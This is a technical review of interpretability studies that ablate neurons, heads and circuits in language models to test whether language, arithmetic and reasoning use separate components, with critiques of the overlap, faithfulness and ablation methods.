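In OPT and Galactica, two model families from Meta, MLP neurons look more specialized than attention. Deleting whole attention heads separated coding ability from text ability less well than deleting MLP or attention neurons did. In Pythia, however, MLP and attention neurons look equally specialized. Pythia is also the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout might therefore make MLP neurons more specialized, although Pochinkov and Schoots had expected it to spread abilities out, and the models also differ in other ways.

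These results are compatible with finding five important math heads, because the experiments select parts of the model differently. A head that fetches operands may be just as active on ordinary text, where its output makes little difference. Selecting heads by a ratio of activations would miss it, but ablating it would reveal its importance for math. The pruning was also far less selective in absolute terms. In the largest OPT model, pruning that removed about 80% of the accuracy on code also removed 20% of the accuracy on general text.

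In a later paper, *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) deleted MLP neurons selected for one kind of text at a time from Mistral 7B until accuracy on that text fell by about 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. The damage mostly spread to related material. For example, removing neurons for biomedical papers lowered scores on medical exam questions. In one exception, deleting the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, compared with 78% after deleting the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves.

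Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in an untrained copy of Mistral with random weights. The neurons selected for different kinds of text overlapped in partly the same pattern as in the trained model, because similar texts contain similar tokens and so activate similar neurons even before training. Overlap between groups chosen by activation therefore partly reflects the vocabulary of the texts. Measuring how much requires a comparison with an untrained model.

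For errors in math, too, the MLP blocks can matter more than any one head. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines cases where a model gets the sign of a result wrong, such as the sign of a determinant. No single attention head carried the wrong sign. On one set of cases, the strongest head had less than 7% of the effect of ablating MLP blocks jointly, and removing that head corrected none of the answers. The comparison is uneven because it sets one head against several whole blocks, but a search limited to heads would have missed the main source of these errors.

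## Whether language is separate from arithmetic and reasoning

A model has to process the text of a word problem to solve it, so its score on word problems depends partly on language. To test whether language and math use separate groups of attention heads and MLPs, researchers can use a hypothesis and some test materials from neuroscience.

### Formal and functional competence

In 2024, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues divided linguistic competence into two kinds. *Formal* competence means getting word forms, grammar and word meanings right. *Functional* competence means using language to do things such as reason, recall facts, follow a story or work out what someone believes. The distinction reflects findings that a network of human brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds strongly to sentences and only weakly to arithmetic, code or music. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026),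 in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, review evidence for and against such a separation in humans. In 2005, Varley and colleagues described patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who had lost much of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with a nested structure. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites newer evidence from patients that logical reasoning does not depend on language either. As evidence against separation, Nakai and Okanoya reported in 2018 that sentences and arithmetic expressions prime each other, meaning that exposure to a structure in one affects the processing of a similar structure in the other.

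### Units that respond to sentences

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) looked for a language network in ten models with the test neuroscientists use to find one in a person. The test uses 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve invented words, such as "lut", "ree" and "umly".

1. Run the model on every sentence and every list, and record the output vector of each layer at the last token.
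2. For each entry of each vector, compute how reliably its activation is higher on sentences:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{sent}} - \bar a_{\text{non}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sent}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non}}/240}}$$

where *ā* is the mean activation on each kind of input and *s*² is its variance.

3. Keep the 1% of entries with the highest *t*.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, so the top 1% is 1,310 units. A layer's output normally includes the residual stream, so each unit is one entry of the stream at one depth, not a head or a neuron. Zeroing a unit deletes what all earlier components have written to that entry. The method can therefore find where the model carries information about language, but not which components produce it.

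The table shows scores averaged over the ten models. SyntaxGym and BLiMP are grammar tests, and GLUE is a broader test of comprehension. The random units come from the other 99%.

| Benchmark | Intact | Language units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

On BLiMP, the model chooses between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50. With the language units ablated, the models produced gibberish instead of completing "The quick brown fox", but they nearly always completed it correctly when random units were ablated instead. The effect of ablation varied a good deal between models. Ablating 0.125% of the units cut Gemma-2B's SyntaxGym score from 80 to 38 but left Llama-3.1-8B's unchanged.

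The units are necessary for grammar, but they may not be specific to it. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report math scores for models without the language units. They expect such a model to fail at any task posed in words because it can no longer understand the question, which they note is different from the human brain. Their evidence for specificity is that the units activate more for sentences than for equations or C++ code. But a unit that activates weakly for equations might still be necessary for solving them.

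In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle raise a more basic objection. A few entries in a model's activation vectors are up to 20 times larger than the others in their layer, and storing those values imprecisely can be enough to break the model. They argue that selecting by activation difference tends to pick these entries, so zeroing them could ruin the model whatever their role in language. But size alone cannot put a unit on the list, because multiplying its activations by 20 scales the standard deviation as much as the difference in means and leaves *t* unchanged. The list may still contain some of these outliers, and random draws would rarely include them because they are so few. Using control units with equally large activations, or setting units to their mean activation instead of zero, would show how much of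 the damage the outliers cause.

### Units for hard problems and for beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two other tests from neuroscience on ten instruction-tuned models. The brain's multiple demand network is more active on hard tasks than on easy ones, whatever their content. To find a counterpart in the models, they contrasted hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. They then ablated the top 1% of units and gave the models math questions with four options.

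Ablating these units lowered the average score by more than one point relative to random ablation in only three models: Phi-3.5-Mini (9.5 points), Llama-2-13B (3.2) and Gemma-1.1-7B (2.6). Three of the ten models scored below 30% when intact, where guessing gives 25%, so ablation could hardly lower their scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected the damage to grow with question difficulty and count Phi-3.5-Mini among the models that fit this pattern. But relative to random ablation, Phi-3.5-Mini lost about 12 points on the easiest questions and 8 on the hardest. The harder sums also contain larger numbers, so the selected units might respond to number size instead of problem difficulty.

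The second test concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or records. They then tested the models on stories in which someone moves an object while another character is present or away. The table shows accuracy in per cent on questions where the character holds a false belief.

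| Model | Intact | Theory-of-mind units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 79 | 63 | 73 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 51 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82 | 77 | 47 |

The units matter more than random ones in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, but in Qwen2.5-3B they matter much less. In Phi, both ablations also raised accuracy to 97% or more on questions where the character saw the move. This would happen if the damaged model usually named the object's real location without considering what the character knew. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialized for theory of mind in four of the ten models and for demanding problems in three, but all ten models in the language experiments had language units.

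### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits instead of sets of active units. They used five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

| Task | Prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Gendered pronouns | The heroine went home because | she |
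| Negative polarity | The customer that the managers liked has | never (not "ever") |
| Hypernyms | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults |

The functional tasks were IOI, Colored Objects, entity tracking (saying which object is in which box), Greater Than and naming a country's capital. For each task, the study ranked edges by attribution patching with integrated gradients and kept the fewest needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The average circuit size ranged from 0.71% of the model's edges for agreement to 3.00% for Colored Objects.

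If a model had one group of attention heads and MLPs for formal competence, the circuits for different formal tasks should overlap, and each should be able to do the others' tasks. The table gives medians over pairs of different tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap of edges (Jaccard) | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

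The last cell has two values because a circuit can transfer in either direction. Two random sets of 1–3% of the edges would have an index of 0.005 to 0.015, so nearly all the circuits share more edges than chance predicts. But the formal circuits share barely more edges with one another than with functional circuits. Differences in size also limit the index. For the agreement and Colored Objects circuits, it could not exceed 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

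Part of the overlap could come from the functional prompts being written in English. To check, the researchers found circuits for bare sums in Llama-3 8B and for repeating the last of four random tokens. These circuits still had an average overlap of 0.09 with formal circuits. The overlap could also come from components that every task needs. All the circuits contain every MLP block, and the edges common to all of them mostly connect one MLP block to another, in both early and late layers. But leaving out this "MLP backbone" lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

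Cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds of task better. When Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual entries of the components' output vectors instead of edges.

But this kind of cluster is not a shared language group. The median of 0.11 for edge circuits means a circuit for one formal task typically restores only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. Clustering compares whole profiles of success and failure, so it can put tasks together because the same circuits fail on them.

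### Why overlap and faithfulness disagree

The overlap index counts every edge equally, but some edges affect the answer much more than others. Suppose the circuits for tasks *A* and *B* have 100 edges each and share ten, so their Jaccard index is 10/190, or 5%. If those ten edges make up 60% of the total effect on *B*, and effects add, circuit *A* has a faithfulness of about 0.6 on *B*. If the circuits instead share 90 edges, their index is 90/110, or 82%. But if the ten edges of circuit *B* that circuit *A* lacks include every connection from the question to the later layers, circuit *A*'s faithfulness on *B* is close to zero.

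Overlap and faithfulness group the tasks differently in these results. IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking have an average overlap of 0.27, among the highest, but they stand out much less as a group when judged by faithfulness. Formal tasks form a group when judged by faithfulness, but hardly at all when judged by overlap.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle argue that cross-task faithfulness is a better measure than overlap of whether two tasks use similar mechanisms, because important edges raise it more than unimportant ones. An overlap index weighted by each edge's effect would have the same advantage in principle, but it would need accurate estimates of those effects, which attribution patching does not provide.

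### The same sum in digits and in words

Functional tasks differ from formal ones in vocabulary and prompts as well as in the ability they require. Kisako and colleagues tried to separate these factors with tasks that change either the expression or what the model has to do with it, while keeping the other fixed.

| Task | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | The answer to 2 × 1 + 3 = is | 5 |
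| Sum in words | The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five |
| Digits to words | The spelled-out form of 2 × 1 + 3 is | two times one plus three |
| Words to digits | The numerical formula for two times one plus three is | 2 × 1 + 3 |
| First step | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 × 5 is | 2 × 5 |
| Sentence parsing | The head word of the lowest constituent of the sentence "many students study" is | students |

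They added math word problems and three formal tasks (agreement, gendered pronouns and hypernyms). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3. For each task, they used 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and kept the 2.5% of edges that scored highest under attribution patching with integrated gradients.

Overlap was low for most pairs of tasks. It was relatively high between the two kinds of sum and between the two conversion tasks, but not between sums and conversions. Writing the same sum in words therefore changes the circuit less than asking the model to spell out the sum instead of solving it, so vocabulary alone cannot explain this pattern.

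### Normalizing by the target task's own circuit

A circuit of fixed size may be too small to do even its own task fully, which makes transfer look worse than it is. Let *F<sub>A</sub>*(*B*) be the faithfulness of task *B*'s circuit on task *A*. Kisako and colleagues divide it by the faithfulness of *A*'s own circuit:

$$\text{normalized faithfulness} = \frac{F_A(B)}{F_A(A)}$$

In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in digits has a faithfulness of 0.53 on sums in words. The circuit for sums in words reaches only 0.57 on the same sums, so the digit circuit does 93% as well. Most of the digit circuit's shortfall from full faithfulness comes from limiting the circuits to 2.5% of edges, and very little comes from the change of format.

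Normalization can also mislead if the denominator is small. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for the first-step task has a faithfulness of only 0.24 on that task, and the circuit for hypernyms (such as "roses are flowers") has 0.26 on the same task. Both recover only about a quarter of the model's performance, but the normalized value of 1.08 can make the hypernym circuit look better at the order of operations than the circuit found for that task.

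The next table gives normalized faithfulness in Qwen3-8B, calculated from the scores Kisako and colleagues report. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task the circuits were tested on.

| Circuit | Sum in digits | Sum in words | Digits to words | Sentence parsing | Agreement | Pronouns | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | 1 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
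| Sum in words | 1.02 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Digits to words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 1 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Pronouns | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Hypernyms | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1 |

The circuits for sums are nearly interchangeable with one another but almost useless for the four linguistic tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate, and the first two rows of the table support this conclusion.

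The lower left of the table fits this conclusion less well. The linguistic circuits recover 33% to 48% of what the arithmetic circuits achieve on sums. For sums in digits, the range is 23% to 77% across the three Qwen models and Llama, but at most 22% in Gemma. The separation is therefore one-sided in four of the five models. In Qwen3-8B, the hypernym circuit does much better on sums in digits (0.48) than on agreement (0.06) or pronouns (0.08), which would be unexpected if it belonged to a language group that excluded arithmetic.

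The MLP backbone could explain this. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic relies heavily on MLP blocks, so any circuit that includes many connections between them might restore part of the model's performance on sums. Kisako and colleagues similarly suggest that a few high-impact edges may support several tasks. Matched random sets of edges would provide a baseline. If they also scored about 0.4 on sums, the result for linguistic circuits would not be specific to language.

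The conversion circuit's score of 0.80 on sums in digits is also surprising, since spelling out an expression requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues attribute such transfer to surplus edges, because conversion needs fewer than the fixed 2.5% of edges. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task with faithfulness above 0.85, the conversion circuits transferred less and arithmetic and language separated more clearly. Raising the fixed size to 5% left the broad pattern unchanged.

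### Parsing an expression and parsing a sentence

The two parsing tasks test most directly whether language and arithmetic share a mechanism. In "6 + 2 × 5", the model has to group the 2 with the 5. In the sentence task, it has to group "many" with "students" in "many students study", but "often" with "study" in "students often study". If one mechanism handled both kinds of structure, each circuit should be able to do the other's task. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence circuit reaches a normalized score of 0.32 on expressions, and the expression circuit reaches 0.20 on sentences. The agreement circuit, which has no obvious connection with the order of operations, scores higher on expressions, at 0.54.

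That last figure is probably inflated because Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer. For "6 + 2 × 5" and its corrupted version "6 × 2 + 5", the circuit only has to rank "2" above "6". In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the nine other circuits scored between 0.40 and 0.45 on this task before normalization, whatever task they were for. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer in Qwen3-8B, the agreement, pronoun and hypernym circuits did worse.

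The expression circuit does not do well on sums either, scoring 0.40 on sums in digits. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may rely on many heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues describe, rather than parsing an expression step by step before calculating. If so, the absence of a shared parser would not mean that the model has a separate one for arithmetic.

Kisako and colleagues also clustered the circuits by their rows of normalized scores. They measured agreement between models with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The index averaged 0.45 to 0.63, depending on the number of clusters. The two parsing circuits were sometimes near each other even though neither could do the other's task, so the clusters alone are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

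### One language group or several

The sentence-selective units and the circuits may be different parts of the same process, because the methods that find them use different contrasts. A circuit search compares two grammatical prompts, so it misses components that respond the same way to any English sentence. Comparing sentences with non-words is suited to finding those components. A model could therefore have one group of components that processes sentences in general, and different circuits for agreement, pronouns and hypernyms.

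The results are harder to reconcile with a single group that does all the formal tasks, as the language network seems to do in humans. If the same edges determined the answer in every formal task, the circuit for one formal task should work much better on the others than it does.

The choice of contrast also limits the evidence that arithmetic is independent of language. Kisako and colleagues tested the circuit for sums while setting all other edges to their values on another sum, which leaves general language processing in place. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect models without language units to fail every verbal task, which suggests that the circuit depends on that processing.

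An experiment closer to the studies of aphasia would ablate the sentence-selective units and then give the model sums such as "36 + 59 =", which require no English. If the model still added correctly but its grammar collapsed, and ablating equally active control units did not have this effect, the sentence-selective units would be both necessary for language and specific to it. Even then, the result might not extend to other kinds of reasoning, since Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines several capacities that are separate in the human brain.

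## Forty-six tasks in four cognitive domains

Han and colleagues divide functional competence into formal, physical and social reasoning, and add language as a fourth domain. They took the four domains from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a different network of human brain areas. If language models are organized the same way, two tasks should share many MLP neurons when they come from the same domain and few when they don't.

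### The tasks and the models

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have different right answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Original prompt → answer | Altered prompt → answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses → stand | The actress → stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 86 + 15 = → 101 | 86 + 16 = → 102 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Flashlight on rough charcoal → absorbs | Flashlight on a shiny steel blade → reflects |
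| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali lauded Wei in front of the class → proud | Ali shamed Wei in front of the class → ashamed |

The language tasks mostly test agreement, but some test invented plurals and hypernyms. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, four are logic, and seven involve code or simple algorithms such as sorting numbers. The physical tasks cover questions such as whether an object will float, bounce or melt, and the social tasks concern emotions, beliefs, roles and norms. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested many of these tasks in brain experiments, so the assignment of tasks to domains is partly a hypothesis.

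The study used six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. A model gets a minimal pair right only if it prefers the correct answer on both versions, so guessing scores 25%. A task counted for a model only if the model got at least 60% of the task's pairs right, and the analysis used only the pairs it got right. Qwen2.5-72B qualified on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35.

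Han and colleagues then used attribution patching to score every neuron at the last token of the prompt. They summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs of a task and kept the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Because the scores are summed, a neuron can belong to a task's group without mattering on every example.

The groups for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language also has neurons in early layers. Any separation is therefore between neurons in the same MLP blocks. The experiments don't cover attention heads.

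### Overlap compared with chance

The average overlap, measured as a plain Jaccard index, is 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. Random groups of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, or about 0.1% if half the neurons had positive scores, since only those could enter a group. Even the overlap between domains is therefore at least 30 times chance, and within domains it is about 130 times chance or more.

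In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, each group has 1,769 neurons. On average, two groups from the same domain share about 390 neurons, and two from different domains share about 90. Two random groups would share between two and four.

This baseline is somewhat too low because the important neurons cluster in certain layers. But even if they all came from the same tenth of the model, the index for random sets would be only 0.5%. Tasks as different as solving an equation and judging someone's behaviour must share some neurons, perhaps ones that help select an answer at the end of any prompt.

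Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by their overlap. The groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. They fixed the number of clusters in advance, so this doesn't show that the tasks naturally divide into four groups. In all six models, the overlap within domains was at least 3.5 times the overlap between domains.

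### Ablating one task's neurons during another

Overlap doesn't show whether a model needs the shared neurons, so Han and colleagues ablated each task's group while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, a total of 2,070 combinations. Under counterfactual ablation, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The groups are the same size in both cases, so the number of ablated neurons cannot explain the difference.

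The next table gives the results by domain. "Own" means the neurons of another task in the same domain. The last two columns show the results of ablation across domains in each direction.

| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Drop from ablating own neurons | Drop it causes in other domains | Drop other domains' neurons cause in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
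| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain and social reasoning the least. Neurons for other social tasks matter only about twice as much to a social task as neurons for other domains do, and neither direction of this comparison reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146). AlKhamissi and colleagues had also found units specialized for theory of mind in fewer than half of the models they tested.

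The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. With each domain weighted equally, the average is 19.1. Many of the formal tasks are close variants of one another, such as additions with two or three operands, written in digits or in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt layout, with two solved examples before the question. Some of the sharing within domains could therefore come from similar prompts, although Han and colleagues report that math shares more neurons with code than with physical reasoning.

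In one example, Qwen2.5-32B was asked how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of its language neurons zeroed, the model still gave the right physical account but made grammatical errors. Zeroing the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons instead left its sentences grammatical but made its conclusions wrong. This is a double dissociation in free text rather than in a choice between two answers, but it is only a single example.

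### Could shared vocabulary explain the domains?

Physical tasks mention materials and social tasks mention feelings, so a model might use the same neurons for two physical tasks only because both contain words like "glass" and "metal". Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts.

| Measure of similarity | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
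|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| SBERT (vectors for whole sentences) | 0.39 |
| GloVe (vectors for words) | 0.36 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own token vectors | 0.04 |

They then used regression to test whether two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicts. Tasks from the same domain did share more, with all four measures of similarity. But the coefficient for belonging to the same domain was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. SBERT represents the meaning of a sentence most fully, so a measure that represents meaning better still might reduce the coefficient further.

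Their other reply uses GPT-2 small as a baseline. GPT-2 got 77% of the language pairs right but no more than 9% in any reasoning domain, usually because it preferred the same answer to both versions of a prompt. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap between domains, but only 1.6 times when the language tasks were excluded. Han and colleagues conclude that the division into domains appears only in a model that can do the tasks. They call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. This overstates the gap, because the difference between overlap within and between domains was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models.

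GPT-2 is also an imperfect control for vocabulary, because a larger model represents the meanings of words in more detail. One could instead give a large model the same physical scenarios and ask it to repeat one of the words. If the neurons for this task overlapped with those for physical reasoning as much as the neurons for two physical reasoning tasks overlap, vocabulary would explain the result after all.

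### Larger groups are less specific

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with groups of different sizes. The table's overlaps are averages over the six models. Its drops in accuracy come from Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally. The chance values are for random sets of each size.

| Neurons kept | Chance overlap (%) | Overlap within (%) | Overlap between (%) | Drop within | Drop between |
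|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The drop is significantly larger within a domain than between domains at every group size, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.1%. The ratio of the two drops varies with group size, from 13 for the smallest groups to less than 3 for the largest.

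Han and colleagues point out that larger sets of neurons overlap more by chance. But when each set holds 5% of the neurons, chance accounts for only 2.6 of the 10.2 percentage points of overlap between domains. They also suggest that the highest-ranked neurons are the most specialized, and the ablations support this. Ablating a group small enough to leave other domains almost intact removes less than a fifth of the accuracy in its own domain, while ablating one large enough to lower accuracy there by 43 points also lowers it in the other domains by nearly 17 points.

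### What minimal pairs leave out

Comparing minimal pairs, like any counterfactual comparison, misses neurons that have the same activation on both prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every addition prompt, and the model cannot add without it. The difference between its activations on "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" is 3 − 3 = 0, so the neuron scores zero however large the gradient is.

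Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend using several kinds of altered prompt if a task can vary in several ways. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the kind of alteration can change the result. Corrupting prompts about facts with random noise made the MLP blocks around layer 16 appear to matter most, but replacing words instead produced no noticeable peak there.

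For some of the 46 tasks, the method could miss the neurons that do the reasoning. Three of the four logic tasks change only the question, from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" The premises and what follows from them are the same in both versions. A neuron that works out the conclusion would behave identically on both and score zero, while neurons that handle "right" and "wrong" would score highly. Similarly, one of the physical tasks asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and its altered version asks which is harder. Both questions require the same knowledge about bottles and bricks.

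The ablations have the same limitation. A neuron from the subject–verb agreement group could be essential for addition but have the same activation on both versions of every sum. Replacing its activation on one version with its activation on the other would then change nothing, so the experiment would wrongly suggest that addition doesn't need it. This could partly explain why ablating language neurons caused a drop of only 0.5 points on other domains.

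Zero and mean ablation avoid the problem because they remove a neuron's contribution even if it is the same on both versions. Han and colleagues ran both ablations on Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
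| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Zeroing the language neurons lowers performance in other domains by only 0.7 points, so performance there can depend very little on a constant contribution from these neurons. The objection to the ablations therefore does not hold, at least in this model.

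The three ablation methods do not answer the objection to the selection, because Han and colleagues applied all three to the same neurons, which they had chosen by comparing minimal pairs. A neuron that is essential to every domain but constant within each pair would never enter any group, so no type of ablation could reveal its role. Scoring neurons only at the last token hides still more, because a model may do much of the processing needed to understand a sentence at earlier positions. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in early layers parse the problem before reasoning begins. If so, the reasoning groups depend on language processing, even if the two share few neurons.

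The missing neurons could make the domains look more or less separate than they are. Including neurons that all tasks need would increase the overlap between domains, while including neurons that detect arithmetic prompts would increase the overlap among arithmetic tasks.

The table also shows that much of the damage under counterfactual ablation comes from giving the model wrong information, as Han and colleagues point out. The average drop within a domain, across the four domains, is 18.3 points under counterfactual ablation but about 5 under zero ablation. For social reasoning, zero ablation lowers scores by 1.5 points on other social tasks and 0.6 points on other domains, so the effect specific to social tasks is less than one point. The model can therefore do most tasks without the top neurons of a related task, though wrong values in those neurons can cause errors.

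### Finding groups without choosing domains first

Han and colleagues decided which tasks to compare before they looked for neurons. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm sort the neurons and the prompts at the same time. They recorded how active each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) was on a varied set of instructions. The algorithm then divided both neurons and prompts into *K* modules so as to maximise

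$$\text{average activation within modules} \times \text{balance of module sizes}$$

The second factor keeps the algorithm from producing one huge module and many tiny ones. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared as modules whether *K* was 10, 15 or 20. With larger values of *K*, broad modules split into narrower ones, such as creative and formal writing.

These modules cannot show whether capabilities use separate neurons, because the algorithm rules out overlap by assigning every neuron to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues also evaluated the modules by their activations, without ablating them. Similar texts can activate similar neurons because they share vocabulary, which Pochinkov and colleagues saw even in an untrained model. Yu and colleagues used the average activation of each module to predict a prompt's category. With 20 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, their method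 was about 82% accurate, but K-means clustering reached 79–80%. Almost any sensible grouping of the neurons therefore retains much of the information about categories.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, combined an unsupervised search with causal tests. Their attribution score for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is the size of

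$$\text{activation} \times \text{gradient}$$

which estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. It needs no altered prompt, so a neuron with a constant activation can still score highly. Shilov and colleagues did the following:

1. Find the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at the last token of ten million prompts.
2. Link neurons that are important on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies predict.
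3. Divide the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. On new prompts, zero a community to test whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, keep it and zero the other neurons in the same layers.

Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. They called these neurons "always on", left them out of the communities, and kept them running in the sufficiency tests. A comparison of minimal pairs could miss widely shared neurons like these.

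One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model prefer words that begin with a vowel after "an". Zeroing all six changed the model's continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six neurons and four always-on neurons, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, most predictions after "an" hardly changed. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others could compensate.

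For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community was necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that passed the tests across twelve or more layers. The attention heads and the MLP blocks in other layers kept running, so even these communities are not independent.

Most communities are much narrower than a cognitive domain. According to labels assigned by another language model, about 42% complete common phrases, 20% suppress particular tokens, 4% deal with retrieval or computation, and 3% deal with grammar. The limit of 128 neurons biases the search toward narrow functions, so it was very unlikely to find a single group for all formal reasoning. A domain could still consist of many small groups, some shared between its tasks.

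### Interference as an explanation

Han and colleagues also suggest that separate groups form because separation prevents different computations from interfering with each other. In the brain, specialization might save energy because fewer neurons have to be active at once, but this wouldn't explain separation in language models, whose training doesn't penalise active neurons. They propose two ways that separation could prevent interference.

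The first concerns processing. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to rule out suspects by deduction, infer their motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. The model must represent all this at once without confusing one kind of information with another. The second concerns learning. If the same neurons serve social reasoning and arithmetic, a change in their weights that improves one can damage the other. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) likewise argues that if two functions use separate weights, training can change one without affecting the other.

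None of the experiments on the 46 tasks tests this hypothesis. Shilov and colleagues speculate similarly about their small communities, and say that their experiments don't test the idea either.

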